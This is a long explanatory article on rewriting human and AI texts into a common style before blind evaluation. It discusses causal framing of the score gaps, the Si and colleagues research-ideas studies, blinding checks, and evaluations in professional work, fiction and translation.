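# Rewriting Texts to a Common Style Before Comparing Human and AI Work

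## What normalization is and what a blind comparison measures

Style normalization means rewriting texts from different sources into one common style before anyone judges them. Researchers use it mostly in blind comparisons of human and AI work, in which a judge scores or ranks texts without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote each one. The results inform claims about capability, such as whether a model can answer a doctor's question about a drug as well as a specialist can, and sometimes about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend. People and models tend to write differently, so even with the author's name removed, a judge may recognize the style and score the text by its origin.

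Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and a person and an AI model each reply. The answers and rewrites below are made up for illustration.

| | As written | After a rewrite to a common style |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Don't put it in the fridge!! Cold makes the starch firm up way quicker. I tried it with two halves of one loaf and the fridge half was like cardboard by day 2. Freezer's fine tho | Bread stales faster in a refrigerator because cold makes the starch firm up sooner. In a test with two halves of one loaf, the refrigerated half was hard by the second day. Freezing does not cause this problem. |
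| AI model | Great question! Starch recrystallizes faster at temperatures just above freezing, a process called retrogradation, and this makes the crumb firm. **Tip:** slice the loaf, freeze it, and toast the slices straight from the freezer. | Bread stales faster in a refrigerator because starch recrystallizes sooner just above freezing, which makes the crumb firm. To keep bread longer, slice it, freeze it and toast the slices from frozen. |

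The rewrite removed the exclamation marks, the "tho", the compliment and the bold tip, as intended. It kept the kitchen experiment, so a judge might still reasonably suspect that a human wrote that answer. It also unintentionally removed the technical name of the process from the AI answer, so a curious reader could no longer look it up.

The *source* of a text is the person, AI model or mixture of the two that produced it. *Content is* the claims, reasoning, details and order of ideas in the text. *Style* is the word choice, sentence form, tone, length and formatting used to express them. The *rewriter* is the model or person that normalizes the text, and the *judge* is the person or model that scores or ranks the results. The kitchen experiment is an example of a *source leak*, which is information about the source that remains after normalization. The missing technical term is an example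 of an *off-target change*, which is a change to something the rewriter was told to leave alone.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same line between content and style in *IdeaLens*, a detector for AI-generated ideas. They define a document's ideas as "what its author decided to say", as opposed to the words. Content and style overlap, however. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) studied how to estimate the effect of a property like politeness on how fast an email gets a reply. Their model of a text has a part that depends only on the tone, a part that depends only on everything else, and a part that depends on both. Hedging is an example of this overlap. "This may cause bleeding" and "this causes bleeding" differ by what looks like tone, yet a pharmacist would call them different claims. Hedging can also reveal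 the source. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models explain how they recognize AI text, and the explanations included hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose. A rewriter that removes hedges to hide the source also changes how much certainty the text expresses.

### Kinds of normalization, from light to heavy

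Applied to the person's answer about bread, the usual methods would give something like this (again invented):

| Method | The person's answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Removing names and formatting | The same words, without the username, in a standard font |
| Shared template | Reason: cold makes the starch firm up way quicker. Evidence: two halves of one loaf, fridge half like cardboard by day 2. Advice: freezer's fine tho |
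| Length matching (under 20 words) | Don't put it in the fridge!! Cold makes the starch firm up way quicker. Freezer's fine tho |
| Light editing | Don't put it in the fridge. Cold makes the starch firm up much quicker. I tried it with two halves of one loaf, and the fridge half was like cardboard by day 2. The freezer is fine, though. |
| Full paraphrase by a language model | The rewritten version in the first table |
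| Reduction to an outline | Cause: effect of cold on starch. Evidence: informal side-by-side test. Advice: freeze instead. |

The order is approximate, because a tight word limit can remove more content than a careful paraphrase. Here the limit removed the only evidence in the answer.

Several medical studies change only names and formatting. *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, which compares two AI systems with each other, treats a uniform font and type size as part of the blinding. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, the researchers removed only the chatbot's disclaimers and its recommendations to seek professional advice. Even this may change more than style, since "see a doctor" can be the most important line in a medical answer.

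Light editing can fail to hide which texts an AI wrote. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from physicians and from ChatGPT to 70 drug queries at a German hospital. The researchers deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence", shuffled each pair and labelled the answers A and B. Their three evaluators still recognized 98.6%, 100% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot's median answer was 186 words long and the physicians' was 77, so length alone was a strong hint. The study used the free ChatGPT of 2023, so it is useful evidence about blinding but tells us little about what models can do now. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which people could hardly tell the sources apart. In one of them, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.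 How well judges can identify the source evidently depends a lot on the texts and on the judges.

A shared template fixes the headings but leaves the wording to the writers. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, gave the same template to both the humans and the AI, then had a language model restyle the proposals. Researchers can also match length when the text is generated, before any rewriting. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT for about as many words as the human reply had. But it is hard to treat length as purely a matter of style, because a longer answer has room for more facts. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes one model's preference for a needlessly long answer to the extra information in it.

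Light editing corrects spelling, grammar and the odd phrase, while a full paraphrase replaces nearly every sentence. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) has a rewriting step that puts human annotators' comments into a standard format so that writing style has less influence on the evaluation. Heavier editing can make a detector more likely to flag human text as AI. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI prose, on human essays from a public benchmark. It flagged 54.6% of them as AI after a language model had made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the original content. On a different benchmark it flagged only 42.8% of model-written paraphrases, so how far a rewrite moves text towards AI style probably depends on the rewriter and the instructions. When a language model does the rewriting, the "common" style is closer to AI prose, so the human text has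 to change more.

An outline discards the most. To train their detector, Rajendhran and colleagues turned each document into a list of items, each with a role (such as "event account" or "evaluation") and a short description of its content, and then had a model paraphrase the list to remove copied wording. Pangram 4 labelled 8.5% of the outline text from human documents as human before the paraphrase and 0.3% after it. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the paraphrased outlines scored 0.76 against their source documents, while unrelated pairs scored 0.26. That suggests the gist survives, but the scores don't show whether the details do, and a judge of quality may care mostly about details. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies the same idea to scoring, extracting "sanitized semantic content" from expert and AI work before a model compares the two.

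### The as-written gap and the same-style gap

An evaluator might want to know how the human and AI texts compare as readers would get them. The difference between their scores on the original texts is the *as-written gap*. The evaluator might instead want to know how the texts would compare if they had the same style. The difference between their scores after normalization is the *same-style gap*.

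Causal inference, the study of what changes when someone intervenes on a system, has names for both. The picture behind them has two routes from source to score:

source → content → score

source → style → score

If both sources answered the same questions, the as-written gap is the *total effect* of source on score, along both routes together. Fixing the style closes the lower route, and what remains is a *controlled direct effect*, where "direct" only means "not by way of style". In the notation of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adapted to this case with $Y$ for the score and $t$ for the chosen common style:

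$$\text{as-written gap} = E(Y_{\text{AI}}) - E(Y_{\text{human}})$$

$$\text{same-style gap} = E(Y_{\text{AI},\,t}) - E(Y_{\text{human},\,t})$$

Positive numbers favor the AI. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for education researchers, has a small numerical example of the same structure. The direct route contributes 0.35. The indirect route has two steps, of 0.2 and 0.65, and contributes 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The total effect is 0.48, but an analyst who holds the intermediate variable fixed will find only 0.35. The primer's rule against controlling for an intermediate variable is right only if the total effect is the target.

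Pearl illustrates the choice between measuring total and direct effects with a drug that causes headaches, so that patients who take it also take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or alter the drug's effect. The total effect shows whether the drug helps patients under their existing habits. Deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment requires measuring the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin. Style plays the same role as aspirin when comparing human and AI texts, because it depends on the source and may itself affect the result.

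In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to a chatbot leaderboard, adjusting for length instead of style. They asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This can differ greatly from the raw win rate. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, human judges preferred deliberately concise GPT-4 answers to the standard comparison answers 10.8% of the time, and to length-matched comparison answers 29.6% of the time.

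Subtracting the same-style gap from the as-written gap gives the effect of style in the primer's example because the contributions there simply add up, but this does not work in general. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the controlled direct effect cannot capture the indirect one. Pearl adds that when the variables interact, the direct effect depends on the level at which the analyst fixes the intermediate variable. Suppose the AI answers contain long calculations that judges can follow only when each step has its own line. The AI might then lead by two points in a style with lists and by none in a style of continuous paragraphs. Both numbers are correct same-style gaps, so researchers who report one should name the style they chose.

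The equations also assume a perfect rewriter. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instructed language models to change only one property of a text, such as its sentiment. The models made other changes anyway, and GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos. Such changes cancel out of the gap between human and AI scores only if they move both scores by the same amount. Otherwise, part of the measured gap comes from the rewriter.

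Style also affects the score less directly, through the judge's guess about the source. Hiding the label is supposed to keep beliefs about authorship out of the judgment, but a recognizable style lets judges form them anyway. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) separates the effect of these beliefs from the effect of the text by showing people the same pairs of human and GPT-4 passages with the labels hidden, correct or swapped.

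### When style is a nuisance and when it is part of the answer

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post about a leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous chatbots, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine two models. Model A gives correct but terse answers, while Model B is weaker on correctness but gives long, detailed, nicely formatted ones. On which model is better, they write that "the answer is not one dimensional", and they concede that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation.

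Whether to normalize depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An engaging tone can raise the score of a dull idea, so it gets in the way when the evaluator is testing whether a model can come up with a good research idea. But layout is part of the job when the test is whether a client would accept a model's slide deck. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, and its expert graders often considered structure, style, format and aesthetics. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics and GPT-5 on accuracy. Normalizing those deliverables would have removed much of what Claude did well, even though a client would have noticed the difference.

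*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) treats style as an outcome. Readers saw pairs of human and AI excerpts and judged which was better written and, separately, which better captured a given author's style and voice. Rewriting the excerpts into a common style would have left nothing to compare on the second question. Asking separate questions is an easy precaution in other studies too. Krichevsky and colleagues had their evaluators rate quality of information and quality of language on different scales. This helps only to the extent that evaluators can keep the two apart.

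### Detectors, authorship attribution and model judges

AI-text detectors are usually classifiers trained on labelled examples. Pangram describes training one on human texts, AI-edited versions of them, and fully AI-generated counterparts. The developer of such a detector then sets a threshold to keep the *false positive rate*, the share of human texts wrongly labelled as AI, very low. Authorship attribution is the task of identifying which person wrote a text. The conventional method, as *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes it, feeds measured features of the writing to a trained classifier. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains a separate language model on each author and checks which one predicts the text best. This also worked, though less well, on content words alone, so what most people would call style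 isn't the only thing that identifies an author. Frontier models can now do both tasks from a plain prompt, and Desai and colleagues found them about as good as trained detectors at recognizing AI prose.

A model judge is a language model instructed to evaluate texts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three forms of judging: scoring texts singly, picking the better of two, and ranking a list. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, warns that model judges may favor longer texts, certain writing styles, texts in a particular position in the presentation order, or systems similar to themselves. *Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favor its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Human judges also disagree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their experts agreed 71% of the time.

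### Three views on what to do about style

One approach is to rewrite the human and AI texts into a common style before judging them, as Si and colleagues did. Another is to judge the texts as written. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may have worked out which model produced what. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. A third approach is to leave the texts alone and correct for style in the statistical analysis, as Dubois and colleagues do for length and Li and colleagues do for length and formatting.

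Part of the disagreement is about which gap matters, and no experiment will resolve that. Evidence can help answer the other questions, which are whether rewriting hides the source from judges who are now very good at identifying it, whether it preserves the content of human and AI texts equally well, and whether it changes the verdict.

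## The case for rewriting both sides into one style

Reviewers who judge AI's research ideas usually read them as written proposals, and they respond to the tone and polish as well as to the idea. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, for instance, automated originality scores were 1.46 standard deviations higher for AI answers than for human answers, but the gap shrank to 0.80 after a rewrite made the AI answers sound more human. Both people and language models also prefer writing that they believe a person wrote, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025).

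Adding reviewers won't remove this bias. Individual quirks of taste average out as the panel grows, but a shared preference for one style doesn't, and style is correlated with source. If nearly all the AI proposals are polished and the human ones are often chatty, a thousand reviewers who like polish will all err in favor of the AI proposals. On this view, a fair test of ideas has to give both sides the same style.

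Rewriting may damage the texts, but supporters of normalization reasonably argue that this damage is easier to detect than the effect of tone on a score. Readers can compare a proposal with its rewrite to check whether an experiment is missing, but they can't tell from a score of 6 out of 10 how much of it was for the tone.

Chenglei Si, who led the most fully developed example of this approach, gave similar reasons in *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Some human proposals in the study had ungrammatical sentences, and others had an informal, engaging tone that readers wouldn't expect from an AI. Si worried that some reviewers might prefer humans and favor those proposals, even though neither feature had much to do with the content.

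### The 2024 study of research ideas

Si and colleagues compared ideas from experts in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, with ideas from an AI system. All the ideas were about prompting, which here means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are out of date as evidence about what AI can do, but the study's design is still worth examining in detail.

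Forty-nine experts, mostly PhD students, each wrote one idea within 10 days. Each was paid $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. Each expert picked one of seven topics, such as factuality or coding, and the AI system produced an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, the AI might have chosen safer topics than the humans, and reviewers who found those topics dull would have marked it down.

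The AI system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then ranked these in a tournament, with the model picking the better of two proposals. The study had three conditions with 49 ideas each: the experts' ideas, the AI system's top picks, and AI ideas that Si picked by hand from the same pool. The two AI conditions had 17 ideas in common, so they aren't independent tests. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, and every reviewer saw at least one human and one AI idea.

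Every proposal had to follow a template with a title, the problem, the reasons for tackling it, the method, a detailed experiment plan, sample inputs and outputs, and an alternative in case the method failed. Researchers can signal competence by adding examples and implementation details, so the template required these in every proposal to even out the level of detail.

A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, to match the wording and layout of a sample. The prompt, which Si and colleagues published in full, allowed changes to punctuation, capitalization, line breaks, bullet points and informal phrasing, and ruled out nearly everything else. The model had to keep every example, data source and bracketed clarification, and avoid big changes to the section on the proposed method. Under these rules, it might rewrite an invented line like "we'd just ask LLaMA-2 the same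 thing a bunch of times and see if it sticks to its story [3]" as "Query LLaMA-3 repeatedly with the same question and measure the consistency of its answers."

The rewriter changed LLaMA-2 to LLaMA-3 in that example because the prompt required it to update any mention of Claude or LLaMA to the latest version. The prompt also required it to remove numbered citations, though citations with authors' names stayed in. Updating the model names probably kept some proposals from looking dated, but it also changed their content, which would be a mistake in a proposal about, say, the weaknesses of older models.

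Si checked that the rewrite had preserved the contents of every human proposal. A second reader would have strengthened this safeguard, because Si had helped design the study and, as the researchers disclose, had expected the AI ideas to do better, while both co-authors had expected no difference. The researchers describe the check only for the human proposals, so an embellishment of an AI proposal could have gone unnoticed.

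### What the reviewers thought of the ideas

The average scores, on scales from 1 to 10, were as follows.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, a 5 meant that an idea differed somewhat from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The AI lead of 0.80 points is therefore most of the difference between an idea too derivative to publish and one that is probably original enough.

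Si and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human ideas in three tests. The data points were individual reviews in the first, each idea's average score in the second, and each reviewer's own difference between AI and human ideas in the third, which corrects for reviewers who are harsh or generous with everyone. Both AI conditions, the hand-picked ideas and the system's own picks, beat the human ideas on novelty in all three tests. On excitement, the hand-picked ideas won in all three and the system's own picks in two. Only the hand-picked ideas had a significantly higher overall score, and only in two tests. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were never significant. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Si said that 9 of the 10 ideas with the highest overall scores came from the AI. Chance alone would put about six in the top ten, because about three fifths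 of the distinct ideas in the study were the AI's.

The reviewers' comments were mostly about substance. They complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or left out baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat). They found human ideas better grounded in earlier work but often incremental. This suggests that enough content survived the rewriting for reviewers to tell strong proposals from weak ones, at least in some respects.

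Reviewers often disagreed, however. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea in half, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half put an idea on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% at the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% for language-model papers at the ICLR 2024 conference. With agreement this low, one reviewer's score is weak evidence of an idea's quality, but an average over more than 100 reviews can still be fairly precise. But averaging can't remove a bias that reviewers share, such as a tendency to overrate proposals that sound novel.

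### Whether the reviewers were really blind

Si and colleagues tested the rewriter by asking experts to tell AI ideas from human ones. The experts were right 50% of the time, which is what we would expect if the rewriter had removed every clue and they were guessing. However, the researchers describe the test as "small-scale" and don't report how many judgments the percentage is based on, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is.

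Suppose the experts made 20 judgments and got 10 right. Judges whose true accuracy was 73% would get 10 or fewer right about one time in 40, and judges whose true accuracy was 27% would get 10 or more right equally rarely. So the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. This result is compatible with pure guessing, but also with judges who are right almost three-quarters of the time. With 50 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%, and with 200 out of 400, to about 45% to 55%. Even these ranges are too narrow if the same few people make all the judgments, because each expert tends to repeat the same mistakes.

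Medical researchers have the same problem with placebos. A patient who knows the pill is real may feel better for that reason, and a doctor who knows may see improvement that isn't there. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials never check whether the blinding worked. Those that do generally ask participants which treatment they think they received, sometimes with "I don't know" as an option, and summarize the answers in a blinding index. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* compares the James, Bang and Simple indices.

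Bang's index is easy to carry over to human and AI texts. Researchers calculate it separately for each group:

$$\text{Bang's index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all answers}}$$

The result is 0 if the guesses are no better than chance, 1 if everyone is right and −1 if everyone is wrong. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, a trial that compared a real laser with a sham device of similar appearance, used this index because participants had to choose between "active" and "sham". Judges typically face the same kind of forced choice between "human" and "AI". *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a trial of genuine and sham chiropractic treatment, uses the rule of thumb that blinding is generally successful if the index is at most 0.30, which in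 a forced choice means at most 65% correct.

Calculating Bang's index separately for each group reveals patterns that overall accuracy hides. If half the texts are human, a judge who labels every text "human" is 50% accurate, the same as with coin flips, but the index is 1 for the human texts and −1 for the AI texts. The chiropractic trial describes a medical version of this called wishful thinking, in which most participants believe they got the genuine treatment whichever one they got.

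Blinding failed in a larger check from a more recent study. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected 32 one-page project plans, 8 by human experts and 24 by AI models from 2025. All the plans shared one template and visual format. The researchers also had ChatGPT correct the grammar and typos in the human plans with minimal changes to the content, but they left the wording of the AI plans alone. Each reviewer then guessed the source of every plan. The researchers report the share of correct guesses, from which Bang's index is easy to calculate.

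| | AI plans identified | Human plans identified | Bang's index, AI plans | Bang's index, human plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 79% | 72% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The human reviewers made 128 judgments in total, so their success is unlikely to be luck, although individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. One reviewer admitted guessing "AI" for a plan after having "already selected two humans". Every index in the table is above 0.30.

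A grammar check is about the lightest kind of normalization, so it would be unfair to blame normalization in general for this. But the clues mentioned in the reviews are a problem for heavier rewriting too. Reviewers took citations with authors and years, references to particular instruments, odd jargon ("donuts", "blobs") and a narrow, feasible scope as signs of a human. Round-number timelines, irrelevant tools and fashionable machine-learning terms made them suspect an AI. A rewriter could replace some of the jargon, but most of these clues are part of the content, and a rewriter that follows instructions will leave them in. The prompt in the 2024 study explicitly protected citations with authors' names. The 50% figure might well not hold up in a larger test as a result. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), in which ten experts compared 5 AI papers with 15 human ones, removed only templates,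 fonts and layouts, which leaves reviewers even more clues.

How much damage a failed blind does depends on how reviewers treat a text when they suspect an AI. Say that they take off $b$ points. The AI side then loses $b$ points for each correct suspicion, and the human side loses $b$ points for each mistaken one. On average, the gap between the two sides shifts against the AI by

$$b \times (\text{share of AI texts identified} + \text{share of human texts identified} - 1)$$

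If judges guess at random, the shift is zero no matter how prejudiced they are, because the prejudice lowers both sides' scores equally. For the human reviewers in the physics study, the shift is about half of $b$. They gave the AI plans 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. If suspicion of AI lowered a plan's score by half a point, the reviewers would actually have thought the AI plans better by about a quarter of a point, despite the nearly tied scores.

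By the same reasoning, the novelty result in the 2024 study is fairly secure. If reviewers recognized the AI ideas despite the rewriting, prejudice against AI would have reduced the AI's lead, so the lead without that prejudice was probably larger than 0.80. Recognition would threaten the conclusion only if reviewers gave ideas they suspected came from AI extra credit for novelty.

Leftover style could also have affected the scores directly, even if reviewers didn't guess who wrote a proposal. The interviewer suggested to Si that a model might be good at choosing words that make an idea sound new when it isn't. Si replied that everything had gone through the same paraphrasing prompt, but conceded that some novel-sounding words may have survived. Some probably did, because the prompt barred the rewriter from renaming methods. One AI proposal in the study was titled "Linguistic Pivot Constellation",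 while a human one was titled "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context". A reviewer could easily think the first more original before reading how it works.

### Length and the missing as-written gap

The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words, and the hand-picked ones 1,174, compared with 902 for the human proposals. Si and colleagues don't state whether they counted before or after the rewriting. They cite the 902 words and the experts' average of 5.5 hours as signs of effort, which suggests that they counted the human proposals as submitted. When they counted may not matter much, since a rewriter that neither adds nor removes details will leave most of the difference in place.

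Reviewers therefore compared texts that were in roughly one style but differed in length by over 30%. It is hard to say whether this helped the AI. A longer proposal has room for more novel elements, but also for more mistakes, and reviewers criticized AI ideas for vagueness despite the extra words. The researchers fit a regression that allowed for differences between topics, reviewers and individual ideas, but didn't include length as a variable. It put the AI lead on novelty at 0.76 points, close to the simple difference.

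All three conditions went through the rewriter, and no reviewers scored the original texts, so the study measured the AI lead only in a common style. With the original texts, the lead might have been smaller if reviewers had liked the chatty human proposals, as Si feared, or larger if they had marked those proposals down for bad grammar. The study therefore can't show whether normalization was necessary, even though it is the leading example of the method. Finding out would have been fairly cheap by the project's standards. At $25 per review, a second full set of reviews, for the unedited proposals, would have cost about $7,450 in fees.

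Normalization also doesn't change which human ideas are compared, so even a fair comparison of these texts is between experts' fairly typical ideas and the AI system's best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 experts thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI system's ideas were selected as the best of thousands.

### Carrying out the ideas

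The reviewers in 2024 had to predict whether an idea would work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had people try the ideas out. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned an idea on a topic they had chosen, without being told where it came from. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews based on the papers and the code.

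The researcher who carried out an idea also wrote it up. Because of the random assignment, neither source had a systematic advantage in who did the writing, so no rewriter was needed to control for style.

The scores before and after, again from 1 to 10 and only for the 43 ideas that people carried out, were these:

| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
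|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure, but it is less clear whether the ranking truly reversed. With each review as a separate data point, the human projects did significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, overall score and soundness, which the first study didn't measure. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent, so it is safer to count each idea once, and then none of the final differences is significant. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is stronger, because that result was significant on all four measures used in both studies even with each idea counted once.

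The main reason seems to be that reviewers could now see results. At the proposal stage, some had said their enthusiasm depended on the experiments working. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than a basic prompt that asks the model for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also paid more attention to weak baselines, missing analyses and high computing costs. Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers had made the AI ideas worse by changing them. They had dropped a planned evaluation by human raters from six AI ideas and no human ones, and that evaluation had made at least one of the six proposals look exciting. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. Reviewers also rated the AI and human projects as about equally faithful to the original ideas.

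Rewriting could not have exposed these weaknesses, because they weren't in the prose. Even a proposal in a neutral style leaves the reviewer to guess whether the method works, and the reviewers guessed poorly. Scores for the proposals mostly correlated only weakly with scores for the finished projects, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Normalization can make a comparison of proposals fairer without making the scores good predictors of how the projects turn out.

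The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain this way. Running an experiment shows whether a method works, but it shouldn't make the method less new. The AI ideas also lost a whole point for novelty, while the scores for human ideas hardly moved. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to spot similar earlier work. The original AI proposals may also have sounded more novel than they were, even after normalization, and this effect may have worn off when a human researcher described the same method in a paper. The follow-up can't separate these explanations, since the reviewers got new wording and new evidence at the same time.

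Luck probably also accounts for some of the fall. The AI ideas that people carried out had unusually high scores to begin with, at 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with averages of about 5.5 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The human ideas in the follow-up had started slightly below their own average. When scores are this noisy, high ones tend to fall on a second reading and low ones tend to rise. On effectiveness, this could explain up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls, which is less than half.

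Outcome tests like this also take a lot of time. The 43 researchers spent about 4,400 hours on the projects, while the reviews of the original proposals had taken under 160 hours in total.

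## The case for judging texts as they were written

Suppose two advisers tell a tenant how to get a deposit back. One writes, "Object in writing by 14 March or you lose the money." The other writes, "It should be noted that any objection would ordinarily fall to be made in written form no later than 14 March, failing which entitlement to the sum may lapse." A rewriter could turn both into "The tenant must object in writing by 14 March or lose the deposit." A judge would then rate the advisers as equally good, even though a tenant in a hurry might well have understood only the first adviser.

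On this view, clarity, precision, voice and a fitting length are part of a writer's skill, and they affect how well a text serves its readers. Rewriting also means that judges compare a person plus a rewriter with an AI model plus a rewriter, using texts that neither side would have submitted. If the rewriter writes better than the person and about as well as the AI, it improves the person's text but barely changes the quality of the AI's. It may also change the meaning of either text.

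Supporters of normalization can reasonably answer that they only want to compare the ideas, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals, but many evaluations are about finished work.

### Evaluations that leave the work alone

In GDPval, the test of professional tasks, experts ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, using the client's request and the reference files. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues left the style and content unchanged "to preserve sample identity", so the work still contained clues to who had produced it, such as OpenAI's em dashes, Claude's frequent use of the first person and Grok's mentions of its own name.

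GPT-5 lost to the human experts mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Rewriting all the work into a clean template before judging it would have hidden both the errors and the improvement. The models are from 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

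Style matters even more in fiction. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from graduate creative writing programs competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of blind comparisons. After the models were fine-tuned (trained further) on the authors' complete works, the judges preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. The fine-tuning probably changed the models' prose more than their ideas.

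Judging the texts as written does make the result depend on who reads them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges preferred the AI writing throughout. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with graduate training in writing strongly favored human excerpts over those from prompted models, while general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. The general readers also barely agreed with one another about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

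Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) offer an explanation for such conflicts in *The Reader is the Metric*. They modeled the preferences of 101 readers in five datasets and found two broad groups. One group, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich wording, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its theme and varies its rhetoric. An evaluator who judges the texts as written therefore has to decide which readers the work is for.

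A single preference score can also miss what readers notice. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compared ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition with new stories of the same length that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know the stories' origin found the AI stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better. Asking about kitsch would make little sense after a rewrite, because much of the kitsch is in the wording.

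### Machine translation in 2018

Treating both sides identically can hide a real difference, as an older dispute shows. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had reached "human parity" with professional translators. By this they meant that the scores for the human and machine translations didn't differ significantly. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

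Scoring isolated sentences was standard practice for good reasons. Rating whole documents cost more. The systems also translated each sentence separately, so any coherence in a machine-translated article was mostly luck, and researchers treated it as noise. That made sense for comparing two machines, but a human translator makes an article coherent on purpose.

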